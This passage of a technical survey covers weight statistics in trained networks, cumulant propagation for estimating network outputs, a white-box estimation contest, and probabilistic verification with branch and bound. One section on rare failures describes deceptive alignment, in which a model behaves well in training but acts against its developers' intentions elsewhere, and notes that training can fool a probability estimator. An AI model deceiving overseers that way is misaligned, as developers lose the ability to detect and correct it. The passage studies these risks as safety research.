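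Hirst and Ramgoolam (2025), in *Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks*, tested independence directly. They trained the same small MNIST network 1,000 times and computed 13 statistics for each of its three 10-by-10 weight matrices, such as the sum of the squared weights and products of weights in the same row or column. They compared the averages with the values expected from the initial distribution. Before training, networks with Gaussian starting weights deviated from these values by 1.06 standard errors on average. After 50 passes through the data, they deviated by 64. For networks with uniform starting weights, the average deviation rose from 0.88 to 234 standard errors.

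Much of this deviation arises because the weights grow, which could happen even if they were independent. The sum of squares deviated most. With Gaussian starting weights, its average in the third matrix rose from 10 to 27. Other statistics do point to dependence. If the weights in that matrix were independent with mean zero, the squares of its ten row sums would also add up to 27 on average. They added up to 20, so weights in the same row tended to offset one another.

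A more general Gaussian model, which allows correlations between weights, fitted the trained matrices well. It predicted additional third- and fourth-order statistics with errors mostly far below one standard deviation. So in these networks, training left the weights roughly Gaussian but no longer independent.

The $\ell_2$ penalty did not restore independence. With the penalty, the later matrices stayed closer to the initial distribution, and many statistics moved away early in training and then partly returned. But clear deviations remained, and the correlated model fitted slightly worse than it did without the penalty.

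Weights are dependent in larger networks too. Fortuin and colleagues found strong correlations between neighbouring weights within convolutional filters. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) reports that the eigenvalue distributions of weight matrices match the predictions for independent random entries at the start of training but have heavy tails by the end. The paper associates these heavy tails with strong correlations.

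*A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023) comes closest to modeling the dependence that matters for ETB. It treats the weights entering a neuron as Gaussian but correlated, with a covariance estimated from 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Replacing the trained weights with random draws from this model gave similar accuracy when the networks were wide. The paper notes that even perfect agreement between the eigenvalue distributions would not prove that the weights are Gaussian. In a block, $a_2$ contains the weights entering the output, so such correlations would break the independence of signs that the proof of Theorem 1 needs.

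The signs probably also depend on the first layer, because training adjusts both layers together. For example, a hidden unit that responds to the shape of a 3 should end up with a positive weight towards the score for 3. A direct test would take a trained block, randomly flip the signs of its output weights many times, and compute the exact range and the ETB interval each time. Theorem 1 guarantees the result on average over these flips. If ETB's coverage is clearly worse with the trained signs than with random ones, that average is a poor guide to the trained network.

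## Estimating the average output of deeper networks

The exact mean and variance formulas for one block work because its hidden units receive Gaussian inputs. In a network with two hidden layers, the second layer's inputs are not Gaussian. A rectified Gaussian variable equals 0 with positive probability and has only one tail, and a weighted sum of a few such variables keeps traces of both features. Thompson and McCrory point out that exact results for a second hidden layer would require the full joint distribution of its inputs.

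Adding one unit to network B is enough to show the problem. The extra unit receives B's output minus 1, so the extended network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(|x_1+x_2|-1)$. If the inputs are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1/3, the mean output is 0.087. The extra unit's input has mean −0.349 and standard deviation 0.492. The formula for a Gaussian input with the same mean and standard deviation gives a mean output of 0.069, which is 20% too low.

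### Keeping only means and covariances

The usual method treats the inputs to every hidden layer as Gaussian, even where they aren't. It computes the means and covariances of a layer's inputs, uses the one-block formulas to get those of its outputs, applies the next weight matrix, and repeats. This discards everything about the distribution except its means and covariances.

Wright and colleagues tested this on random fully connected networks with 100 units per hidden layer. They drew 200 Gaussian input distributions and compared the computed mean and variance of the output with estimates from 75,000 random samples. The ratio of the sampled mean to the computed mean averaged 1.000 for both 4 and 8 layers, with standard deviations of 0.014 and 0.001. For the variance, the average ratios were 1.010 and 1.016. They also tested a convolutional network trained on MNIST by adding Gaussian noise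 to test images. Across its ten output scores, the average ratios were between 0.999 and 1.001 for the mean and between 1.001 and 1.009 for the variance.

These errors are small, though the computed variances are consistently a little too low. The ratio of means can also make the method look more accurate than it is, because when the mean is far from zero, an error that is tiny relative to the mean may still be noticeable relative to the output's standard deviation. Wright and colleagues leave open when the Gaussian approximation can be trusted. Wu and colleagues largely answer that question for wide random networks, and reduce the error further by tracking more than means and covariances.

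### Cumulants and Hermite expansions

Cumulants are a sequence of numbers that describe a distribution in increasing detail. The first-order cumulants of a set of variables are their means and the second-order ones are their covariances. The third-order cumulant $\kappa_{ijk}$ is what remains of the average product of three variables after subtracting everything that the means and covariances account for:

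$$\mathbb E[X_iX_jX_k]=\kappa_i\kappa_j\kappa_k+\kappa_i\kappa_{jk}+\kappa_j\kappa_{ik}+\kappa_k\kappa_{ij}+\kappa_{ijk}.$$

Higher orders follow the same pattern, with one term for every way of splitting the variables into groups. All cumulants of order three and above are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

The ReLU of a standard Gaussian variable has variance 0.341 and third cumulant 0.326, so its distribution is strongly skewed. If a unit in the next layer adds up $n$ independent variables of this kind, with weights of size $\sqrt{2/n}$ and random signs, the sum has variance 0.68 for every $n$, but its third cumulant is typically only about $0.92/n$. The inputs to each layer of a wide random network are therefore nearly Gaussian, and a few low-order cumulants capture most of their deviation from a Gaussian.

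Hermite expansions handle the ReLU. They write a function as a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated with one another when the input is Gaussian. For a standard Gaussian input, the first terms are

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\approx0.399+0.5\,z+0.199\,(z^2-1).$$

The constant term is the mean of the output. The linear term accounts for 73% of the output's variance and the quadratic term for another 23%. Cutting the series off after any term gives the best polynomial approximation of that degree in mean squared error. The coefficients change if the input has a different mean or variance.

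### One layer at a time

Wu and colleagues apply these tools to a fully connected network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) with $L$ hidden layers, no biases, and $n$ units in every layer, including the input and output. The input is a standard Gaussian vector. Their method, cumulant propagation, takes the weights of one particular network and carries its cumulants up to a chosen order $K$ from layer to layer.

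The matrix step is exact. If $z=Wx$, then each cumulant of $z$ is a weighted sum of cumulants of $x$ of the same order:

$$\kappa[z_{i_1},\dots,z_{i_r}]=\sum_{j_1,\dots,j_r}W_{i_1j_1}\cdots W_{i_rj_r}\;\kappa[x_{j_1},\dots,x_{j_r}].$$

For $r=2$ this is the familiar rule $W\Sigma W^\top$ for covariance matrices.

The activation step is approximate because a general formula expresses each cumulant of the outputs as an infinite sum of products of Hermite coefficients and input cumulants, and the algorithm keeps only the leading terms. At $K=2$, it approximates the covariance of two different units' outputs as the covariance of their inputs, $\mathrm{Cov}(z_i,z_j)$, multiplied by both units' probabilities of being on. This is the first term of the series that Wright and colleagues use.

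This shortcut fails when the same unit appears twice. The omitted terms contain higher powers of $\mathrm{Cov}(z_i,z_j)$. For two different units in a wide random network, this covariance is typically of size $1/\sqrt n$, so its powers shrink quickly. But a unit's covariance with itself is its variance, which does not shrink as the network widens, so the error does not shrink either. For a standard Gaussian input, the first term gives a ReLU output variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341.

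Wu and colleagues therefore expand powers of the activation function as well as the function itself. At $K=2$, this amounts to computing each unit's variance from the exact Gaussian formula. If $K$ is odd, they also track one number that summarises the cumulants of order $K+1$. At $K=1$, that number is the sum of the units' variances. Without these two changes, the squared error stops falling as the width grows.

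A third-order cumulant table has $n^3$ entries, so high orders require a lot of computation. For $K\ge3$, a factorized version stores the highest-order table in compressed form, which reduces computation by a factor of about $n$ and gives the same answer.

### A calculation by hand

The extended version of network B is small enough to follow the $K=2$ algorithm with a pocket calculator.

1. The first matrix step gives the two hidden units inputs with mean 0, variance 2/3 and covariance −2/3.
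2. After the ReLU, each unit has mean 0.326 and variance 0.227. The shortcut gives a covariance of $-\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=-0.167$, while the exact value is −0.106.
3. The extra unit receives the sum of both outputs minus 1. Its mean is −0.349, and its computed variance is $2(0.227)-2(0.167)=0.121$, half the true value.
4. The Gaussian formula for one ReLU then gives a mean output of 0.029.

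At $K=1$ the algorithm does not use the covariance and gives 0.130. The last column of the table shows how many random inputs would be needed for their average output to have the same typical error.

| Method | Mean output | Equivalent random samples |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulant propagation, $K=1$ | 0.130 | 29 |
| Cumulant propagation, $K=2$ | 0.029 | 16 |
| Gaussian approximation with exact covariances | 0.069 | 170 |
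| Exact | 0.087 | |

Going from $K=1$ to $K=2$ makes the estimate worse here. The algorithm assumes that different hidden units are only weakly correlated, but the two units of B have correlation −1. This result is a reason for caution when applying the method to very small networks, but it doesn't test the method on the networks it was designed for.

### What the theorems guarantee

In the theorems, $\varepsilon$ is an error tolerance and has nothing to do with the radius of a box. Write $M_\theta(X)_i$ for output $i$ of the network with weights $\theta$ on a random input $X$, and $G_i$ for the algorithm's estimate of its mean. Wu and colleagues prove that

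$$\mathbb E_\theta\Big[\big(G_i(\theta,\varepsilon)-\mathbb E_X[M_\theta(X)_i]\big)^2\Big]=O(\varepsilon^2).$$

The factorized algorithm achieves this in time $O(n/\varepsilon^2)$, which is faster than ordinary sampling by a factor of $n$, up to constants. For the same accuracy, ordinary sampling needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs, and running each one through the network takes time of order $n^2$, for a total of $O(n^2/\varepsilon^2)$.

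The result holds under these conditions:

- The weights are independent Gaussian draws with mean 0 and variance $2/n$.
- The number of hidden layers stays fixed while the width tends to infinity.
- The activation functions are polynomials.
- The tolerance satisfies $\varepsilon^2=O(1/n^2)$ but shrinks no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$.

For looser tolerances, the guarantee is only that the basic algorithm matches sampling, with time $O(n^2/\varepsilon^2)$.

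These times follow from the choice of $K$. The squared error at order $K$ is $O(n^{-K})$, so the algorithm uses the smallest $K$ for which $n^{-K}\le\varepsilon^2$. Since $K-1$ is too small, $n^{K-1}<1/\varepsilon^2$. The basic algorithm takes time of order $n^{K+1}$, which is less than $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. For $K\ge3$, the factorized algorithm takes time of order $n^K$, which is less than $n/\varepsilon^2$.

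ReLU is not a polynomial, so the theorems do not cover the networks in the experiments. Wu and colleagues believe that more work would extend the proof to general activation functions. They also conjecture that the squared error divided by the output variance is at most $c_K(L/n)^K$, where $c_K$ depends only on $K$. If so, accuracy would depend on the ratio of depth to width, $L/n$.

None of these results is an output bound. The algorithm returns one number for the given network, with no interval around it, and the squared error is small on average over random weights. By Markov's inequality, at most 1% of random networks can have a squared error more than 100 times the average, but the algorithm gives no way to tell whether the given network is one of them. Even the exact mean wouldn't determine the largest output.

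### Measurements on ReLU networks

The experiments cover ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers, using five random networks for each setting. Wu and colleagues estimated the reference values by running about 17 billion random inputs through each network. They divided the squared error by the variance of a single output, so an average over $N$ samples scores exactly $1/N$.

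In the main figure, for networks with width 256 and four hidden layers, cumulant propagation beats sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. With two hidden layers, the advantage is a factor of around 1,000. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly than random draws, improves on plain sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. As predicted, the squared error in four-layer networks falls like $n^{-K}$ once the width is large. Networks with GELU and tanh activations gave similar results.

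The method is exact with one hidden layer, but in deeper networks it is inaccurate at small widths, where raising $K$ can increase the error. In some settings the squared error was more than ten times the variance of a single output, so one random sample would have been a better estimate. The error also grew with depth, roughly like $L^K$ at width 256, in line with the conjecture. The error of sampling does not grow with depth, and by eight hidden layers with $K=4$, sampling was more accurate than the algorithm.

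These comparisons count arithmetic operations, excluding redundant work that a better implementation could avoid. In wall-clock time, cumulant propagation still beats sampling with two hidden layers but often loses in deeper networks. Wu and colleagues expect better code to close most of this gap. Even if it does, running more samples is likely to be easier for a single small network.

### Rare outputs

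Sampling is weakest at estimating the probability of a rare event. With $N$ samples, an event with probability much smaller than $1/N$ will probably never occur, so the estimate will be zero.

A Gaussian approximation gives a nonzero answer, but it can be badly wrong in the tail. With the same Gaussian inputs as before, network B's output exceeds 3 with probability 0.00024. For a Gaussian variable with the same mean and standard deviation, the probability is 0.0000009, about 260 times smaller. The true distribution has a long upper tail, and a third cumulant can reflect this skew.

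Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on rare events by replacing the last ReLU layer with a function that is 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability. They used 205 random networks of width 256, set $K=3$, and compared the results with sampling that used a similar amount of computation, which allowed $N=5{,}695$ samples. For probabilities around 100 times smaller than $1/N$, or roughly 2 in a million, the algorithm's relative error was under 30%. It beat every alternative down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times smaller than $1/N$. At still lower probabilities, no method did much better than always estimating zero.

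One of the alternatives estimated the mean, variance and third cumulant of the last layer's inputs from samples, then used the same Hermite expansion. It was more accurate than a Gaussian approximation based on samples, and cumulant propagation was more accurate than both. So the third cumulant helps, and in these networks computing it from the weights is more accurate than estimating it from samples. As with the mean, the estimated probability has no guarantee for an individual network, whereas other methods provide proven tail bounds.

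### Training and trained networks

The estimates are differentiable functions of the weights, so they can serve as a training loss for gradient descent. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this with distillation, in which a student network learns to copy a teacher. The teacher was a random network of width 16, the student had width 8, and both had four hidden layers. The researchers treated the two as a single network with a shared input and computed the average squared difference between the outputs at $K=2$.

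The student learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary stochastic gradient descent using the same amount of computation per step. Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons. The accuracy guarantee applies to random networks, and the student stops being random as it learns. The computed loss also has a consistent bias, whereas errors in the sampled loss vary from step to step and tend to cancel.

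*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center's account of its own work, acknowledges that the method relies on random weights. The method starts from a Gaussian approximation and tracks the lowest-order departures from it, but in a trained network particular high-order departures can matter much more. The proposed remedy is to give the algorithm "advice" about which departures to track, updated at every training step. Nobody has yet shown how to produce that advice in general.

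The good results of Wright and colleagues on a trained MNIST network don't contradict this. They added noise to individual images, so the network had to be nearly Gaussian only around each image, and they did not test rare events. Wu and colleagues also cite Fischer and colleagues (2022), who trained small models on tasks such as MNIST by propagating means and covariances. So low-order propagation is usable on some trained networks, but we can't tell from the theorems when.

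### Attempts to go deeper

After the paper, the Alignment Research Center and the contest platform AIcrowd invited others to improve on it. Contestants received the weights of random ReLU networks and could use any method, including sampling, to estimate the average output of each neuron in the last layer within a fixed computing budget. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in the first phase, on networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers then switched to networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep to make cumulant methods more competitive. Submissions for that phase closed on 17 October 2026.

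*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, shows most clearly how the method loses its advantage as networks get deeper. At $K=3$, the gain over sampling fell from 46 times at depth 4 to 1.3 times at depth 32. The error grew by factors of 3.1, 7.9 and 11.8 as depth doubled from 4 to 8, 16 and 32. An error proportional to $L^3$ would grow by a factor of 8 with each doubling, so the last increase was faster than the conjectured law. This doesn't refute the conjecture, which sets only an upper limit, but it suggests that the law describes the error poorly at this ratio of depth to width.

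The census also offers an explanation. With weights of variance $2/n$, a small error in a layer's computed means passes to the next layer at nearly full size. Each layer also adds its own error, and these errors accumulate over 32 layers. Almost all of the new error comes from units whose inputs could easily be either positive or negative. These findings come from forum posts by contestants, and the census notes that the contestants at the top of the public leaderboard had published nothing.

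Some contestants replaced part of the fixed formulas with learned ones. Pepper (2026), in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, describes an algorithm that carries means, second moments and part of the third cumulants through all 32 layers and learns the remaining corrections from data. *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, a contest forum post, compares a sampling-free estimator with plain sampling using the same amount of compute. The table gives the post's median ratios of the estimator's squared error to that of sampling, so values below 1 favour the estimator.

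| Hidden layers | Width 64 | Width 256 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 2.42 | 1.07 | 0.78 |

The method does better on wider networks and worse on deeper ones, as in the original experiments. But the comparison is with plain sampling, and the strongest published contest entries used more efficient forms of sampling.

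### The argument about rare failures

AI safety motivates this research. Suppose a model causes a disaster on one input in a billion. Ordinary training may never draw such an input, so the loss won't reflect the problem and training won't remove it. Researchers could instead estimate the disaster's probability from the weights, without any example of it, and then use gradient descent to lower that probability. Wu and colleagues argue that this could matter most if conditions after deployment make the dangerous inputs more common.

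The Alignment Research Center also hopes to catch deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training but would act against its developers' intentions in other circumstances. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the plan as estimating how often a model will cause a catastrophe and training it until the estimate is acceptably small. The plan is based on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle: for any architecture and any desired precision, some method based on analyzing the weights does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that architecture. Wu and colleagues conjecture something similar for trained networks, provided the method can also use the training history. If they are right, it should be possible to estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play.

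The rare-event experiment supports the first step of this argument because it recovered probabilities that sampling with the same compute could not detect. But it used random networks, a Gaussian input distribution and an event defined by a simple threshold. A real application would need a method for trained networks. Wu and colleagues also list handling input distributions known only through examples as an open problem. Someone would also have to define "catastrophe" as a function the algorithm can evaluate.

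Training against an estimate adds a difficulty, because gradient descent can lower the estimated probability by making the estimate wrong. With a Gaussian approximation, for example, training could lead to networks like B, where the estimated chance of an output above 3 is 260 times too low. The Alignment Research Center's plan therefore requires an estimator that stays accurate under adversarial pressure. The existing theorems don't provide this, because an average over random weights is little guide to weights that an optimiser has selected.

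## Guaranteed bounds on the probability of an output

Cumulant propagation can estimate the probability of a rare output, but it guarantees nothing about the specific network being analyzed. Other methods fix the weights, assume a distribution for the inputs, and compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability that the output crosses some threshold. Network A can serve as a test case for these methods. Its output exceeds 0.9 with probability $1-(1.9/2)^2=0.0975$ under uniform inputs on the example square, so any method's bounds should contain that value.

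### Sampling needs a sound range

The obvious approach is to run the network on $N$ random inputs and average the outputs. If every possible output lies in an interval of width $w$, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this average $\bar g$ is far from the true mean:

$$P\big(|\bar g-\mathbb E[g]|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-2Nt^2/w^2}.$$

Keeping the error below $t$ with confidence $1-\delta$ therefore takes $N=w^2\ln(2/\delta)/(2t^2)$ samples, which grows with the square of the width $w$. The table shows the result for A with an error of at most 0.01 and 99% confidence.

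| Range used for A | Width | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, [0, 1] | 1 | 26,492 |
| Relaxation with best slopes, [−0.5, 2] | 2.5 | 165,573 |
| IBP, [−1, 4] | 5 | 662,290 |

The loose IBP interval requires 25 times as many samples as the exact range, so a worst-case bound is useful even to somebody who only wants an average.

The range has to be sound, because a range estimated from samples can miss rare outputs. For example, a network might output a million on a millionth of the box and 0 almost everywhere else. Its mean would be about 1, but 26,492 random inputs would all give 0 about 97% of the time. Expected tight bounds can't replace a sound range either. They are [0, 0] for network B, so $w=0$ and the formula would give a sample size of zero, although B's mean output is 2/3.

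Estimating a probability is easier, because each sample counts as 0 or 1, so the range of values has width 1 for every network. With 26,492 samples, the share of outputs above 0.9 is within 0.01 of the true probability with 99% confidence. Rare events are harder, because showing with 99% confidence that an event has probability below one in a million takes about 4.6 million samples without a single occurrence. There is also always some chance that the sample was unrepresentative, a problem the remaining methods mostly avoid.

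### A tail bound from the mean and variance

If the exact mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the output are available, Cantelli's inequality (the one-sided version of Chebyshev's) bounds the upper tail without any sampling. For any $s\ge0$ and $t>0$,

$$P(g-\mu\ge t)\le\frac{\mathbb E[(g-\mu+s)^2]}{(t+s)^2}=\frac{\sigma^2+s^2}{(t+s)^2},$$

and the best choice, $s=\sigma^2/t$, gives

$$P(g-\mu\ge t)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+t^2}.$$

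Network A's output has mean 5/12 and variance 17/144, so the bound on the probability of an output of at least 0.9 is 0.336, more than three times the true probability. The mean and variance alone cannot give a tighter bound, because a quantity that equals 0.9 with probability 0.336 and about 0.172 otherwise has the same mean and variance.

Splitting the square in half improves the bound slightly. On the left half, where $x_1\le0$, the output has mean 1/6 and variance 1/18. On the right half, it has mean 2/3 and the same variance. Cantelli's inequality gives 0.094 for the left half and 0.505 for the right, which average 0.299. The bound is guaranteed only when the mean and variance are exact, so it is not guaranteed when they come from the Gaussian approximation for deeper networks.

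### Two linear functions and their tails

Linear relaxations enclose the whole network between two linear functions of the input, $g^L(x)\le g(x)\le g^U(x)$ on the box. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, observed that these functions also bound probabilities. Whenever $g^L$ exceeds a threshold $a$, so does $g$, and therefore

$$P(g^L(X)>a)\ \le\ P(g(X)>a)\ \le\ P(g^U(X)>a).$$

Both outer terms concern a weighted sum of the inputs, which is far easier to handle than a network. With few independent inputs the distribution of the sum can be computed directly. With many, Weng and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality to the inputs themselves. Write $g^L(x)=w^\top x+d$ and let $\mu_L$ be its value at the centre of the box. If $\mu_L>0$, the margin is positive with probability at least

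$$1-\exp\left(-\frac{\mu_L^2}{2\varepsilon^2\|w\|_2^2}\right).$$

Weng and colleagues require independent inputs that stay in the box and are distributed symmetrically around the centre. The symmetry condition is stronger than necessary, since Hoeffding's inequality only uses the mean of each input.

For A, the lower slopes that gave the best worst-case bound give a lower bound of 0 on the probability, because they turn $g^L$ into the constant −0.5, which never exceeds 0.9. Slopes of 1 gave a poor worst-case bound of −2, but they raise the lower bound on the probability to 0.033, because $g^L$ is then $1.5x_1-0.5$, which exceeds 0.9 whenever $x_1>0.933$. The upper function is $2+(1-\alpha_3)x_1$, which is never below 1 on the square, so the upper bound on the probability is 1. The bounds of 0.033 and 1 enclose 0.0975, but Cantelli's inequality gives a better upper bound.

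Splitting the square at $x_1=0$ and recomputing the relaxation on each half narrows the bounds from [0.033, 1] to [0.05, 0.825]. On the left half, the upper function becomes $\tfrac43+\tfrac23x_1$, which exceeds 0.9 only for $x_1>-0.65$, so this half contributes at most 0.325 instead of 0.5. The right half can still contribute its full 0.5, but its lower function improves to $x_1$, which exceeds 0.9 with probability 0.05.

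PROVEN helps more in high dimensions, where random noise mostly cancels. A worst-case proof needs $\mu_L>\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, while a proof for 99.99% of the noise needs only $\mu_L\ge4.29\,\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. For 784 inputs and Gaussian weights, the second requirement is about five times weaker. The measured gains are much smaller. The table gives the average certified radius over ten test images, computed with CROWN's bounds.

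| Network | Worst case | 99.99% of noise | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0316 | 0.0556 | 76% |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.0240 | 0.0352 | 47% |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 34% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.0019 | 0.0021 | 11% |

This is probably because $g^L$ has to hold on the whole box, so it gets looser as the radius grows and soon becomes negative even at the unperturbed image. Lowering the required probability barely increases the radius. For the first network, going from 99.99% to 5% raises it only from 0.0556 to 0.0582.

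Weng and colleagues also give a version for Gaussian noise, but it is not sound as they set it up. The linear functions bound the network only inside the box, and Gaussian noise can leave it. Weng and colleagues limit each pixel's standard deviation to a third of the radius, so that each pixel stays inside with probability 99.7%. But if the noise is independent across pixels, the probability that all 784 pixels of a digit stay inside is only $0.9973^{784}\approx0.12$. A radius of about 5.4 standard deviations would reduce the share of images outside the box to roughly 0.005%.

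### Splitting the input space

Splitting the square once tightened the bounds, and splitting it further tightens them more. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) use repeated splitting in an algorithm that can make the gap between the bounds as small as desired. The algorithm uses branch and bound, as in worst-case verification, but continues searching after it finds a bad input. For a single probability, it works as follows.

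1. Start with the whole input space as one piece, a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1.
2. Take the undecided pieces with the largest probability, many at a time, and bound the output on each with CROWN.
3. If the property holds everywhere on a piece, add the piece's probability to the lower bound. If it fails everywhere, subtract that probability from the upper bound. In both cases the piece is finished.
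4. Cut each remaining piece in two along one input and return to step 2.

To choose which input to cut in step 4, the algorithm tries a cut along each one, bounds both halves with plain interval arithmetic, and keeps the most promising cut. If an input has no upper limit, each cut is twice as far out as the last, so the remaining infinite piece soon has almost no probability.

For A and the property "the output exceeds 0.9", cutting the square at $x_1=0$ decides neither half, so the bounds do not change. Cutting the square into four vertical strips decides the leftmost one, because A stays below 0.9 there, and the bounds become [0, 0.75]. With 16 equal squares they are [0, 0.5], and with 64 they are [0, 0.25]. The lower bound is still 0 because the region where A exceeds 0.9 is too thin to contain any of the squares.

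The probability bounds are valid whenever the user stops the program. Finished pieces don't overlap, and CROWN's bounds are valid on each, so the pieces counted as successes are a subset of all successes, and the same is true of failures. Boetius and colleagues also prove that the gap between the probability bounds shrinks to zero, provided the network's output equals the threshold with probability zero. This proof doesn't cover the splitting rule used in their experiments, but it does cover a variant that regularly cuts the longest edge and performed comparably. The analysis doesn't account for rounding errors.

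The assumed input distribution must have a formula for the probability of a box. Independent inputs meet this requirement, as do mixtures and Bayesian networks, which describe how inputs depend on one another. For correlated Gaussian inputs, one can add a linear layer before the network to turn independent Gaussians into correlated ones.

The algorithm can also check statements that combine several probabilities. For example, a common fairness criterion requires one group's rate of positive decisions to be at least 80% of another's. The algorithm bounds all the probabilities involved in parallel and uses these bounds to compute an interval for the ratio, tightening them until the ratio's interval lies entirely on one side of 0.8.

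The clearest measurements come from three of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs each. The task is to bound the share of uniformly distributed inputs that violate a safety property. Boetius and colleagues used an old desktop computer without a graphics processor. The exact values come from another tool, which its developers ran on stronger hardware.

| Share of violating inputs | Network 4,3 | Network 4,9 | Network 5,8 |
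|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds after 10 s | 0.17–2.92% | 0.00–3.31% | 0.90–4.13% |
| Bounds after 1 min | 0.61–2.26% | 0.00–1.55% | 1.55–3.10% |
| Bounds after 1 h | 1.12–1.75% | 0.08–0.29% | 1.97–2.57% |
| Exact value | 1.43% | 0.15% | 2.20% |
| Time for exact value | 8 h 46 min | 12 h 21 min | 4 h 35 min |

A sampling-based tool took 20 to 65 seconds to compute upper bounds of 3.61%, 0.73% and 4.52% for the three networks, with 99.9% confidence. For two of the networks, the guaranteed upper bound after ten seconds was already lower than the sampling-based one.

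Progress slows because the undecided pieces line the boundary between success and failure, which has one dimension fewer than the input space. If the pieces are roughly cubes, halving the gap means halving their sides, which multiplies their number by $2^{n-1}$ for $n$ inputs. With five inputs that is a factor of 16, so 60 times as much computation should shrink the gap by a factor of about 2.8. Between one minute and one hour of computation, the gap shrank by a factor of 2.6 for two of the networks and 7.4 for the third. With nine inputs, each halving would multiply the computation by 256, and with 784 inputs the method is impractical unless few inputs matter.

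The other benchmarks also have few inputs. On 125 robustness questions about another ACAS Xu network, the program took a mean of 21 seconds, compared with a reported 33 minutes for an earlier tool, SpaceScanner, on better hardware. Boetius and colleagues also built a fairness benchmark from US census data. The program solved it in under 30 minutes with up to seven input variables but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight, which allow 2.4 billion possible inputs. Widening a four-input network to as many as 10,000 neurons hardly changed the time, perhaps because the larger networks had learned functions no more complicated than the small ones had.

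### Better cuts

Bisection does not take into account where the boundary lies. For network A, cutting the square at $x_1=-0.1$, 0 and 0.9, and the two middle strips again at $x_2=\pm0.9$, gives eight pieces. The exact ranges decide six of them. The other two are small squares with a total probability of 0.005, so the bounds are [0.095, 0.1]. With 64 equal squares, the gap between the bounds was 50 times as large.

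Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, look for such cuts by sampling. They run the network on random points in the most probable undecided piece, favour points whose outputs are close to the threshold, and fit a regression tree to them. The tree divides the piece into boxes, which the paper calls probabilistic hulls, and CROWN then checks each box. The samples affect only the choice of cuts, so the final bounds remain sound even if the samples are bad. The inputs are Gaussian, and the search covers a bounded region with more than 99.999% of the probability. Everything outside that region counts as undecided.

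The comparison is with ProbStar, which tracks the exact linear pieces of a ReLU network and drops the improbable ones.

| Test | Inputs | Hulls: gap | Hulls: time | ProbStar: gap | ProbStar: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, nine networks | 5 | 0.015–0.076 | 47–386 s | 0.046–0.120 | 145–747 s |
| Rocket lander, four cases | 9 | 0.079–0.652 | 13–34 s | 0.357–0.832 | 117–225 s |

The hulls gave the smaller gap in every case, although we can still learn little about the rocket controller's safety from a gap of 0.652. The times favour the hulls partly because they ran on a GPU, while ProbStar ran on CPUs. A basic branch-and-bound method failed to finish any of the nine ACAS Xu problems in two hours. But it always cut the longest edge, so we don't know how the hulls would compare with the better splitting rule of Boetius and colleagues. Li and colleagues also tuned their settings on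 one of the nine networks.

Cutting boxes remains impractical for images. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on hidden units instead, as the best worst-case verifiers do. Within each branch, it computes linear bounds for the network and for the units already split, then bounds the branch's probability as PROVEN does. It always continues with the branch with the largest gap between its probability bounds. The probability of a branch is exact once the branch has no unstable units left, so the search must end. For A, splitting on all three units is enough.

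Choosing which unit to split is harder than in worst-case verification. For a unit deep in the network, the method has only linear bounds on the unit's input, and for some network inputs the lower bound is negative while the upper bound is positive. Splitting on such a unit leaves a gap that no later calculation within those bounds can remove. One version of BaB-prob therefore works through the layers in order, because a unit's input is exactly linear once every earlier unit is known to be on or off. The other version also accounts for how much a split should improve the output bound, which works better on convolutional networks.

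Wang and Tsiotras gave each tool 120 seconds to decide whether the property holds with probability at least 95% under small Gaussian noise. The table shows the share of problems each tool decided from the verification competition's benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Inputs | PROVEN | Boetius and colleagues | BaB-prob, better version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 20.0% | 100% | 95.0% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10.2% | 92.5% | 48.4% |
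| safeNLP | 30 | 35.3% | 41.5% | 99.8% |
| Relusplitter, MNIST | 784 | 18.8% | 18.8% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 49.0% | 7.0% | 57.0% |

Cutting boxes works better with four or five inputs, and splitting on units works better with 30 or more, as the geometric argument suggests. The two methods also give different kinds of guarantee. A branch of BaB-prob is a region with slanted sides, and its probability has no quick formula. Wang and Tsiotras estimate it from random samples, so their verdicts hold with a stated confidence, which is above 99.99% for nearly all problems. The theorem that BaB-prob is sound assumes these probabilities are exact.

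### The whole output distribution

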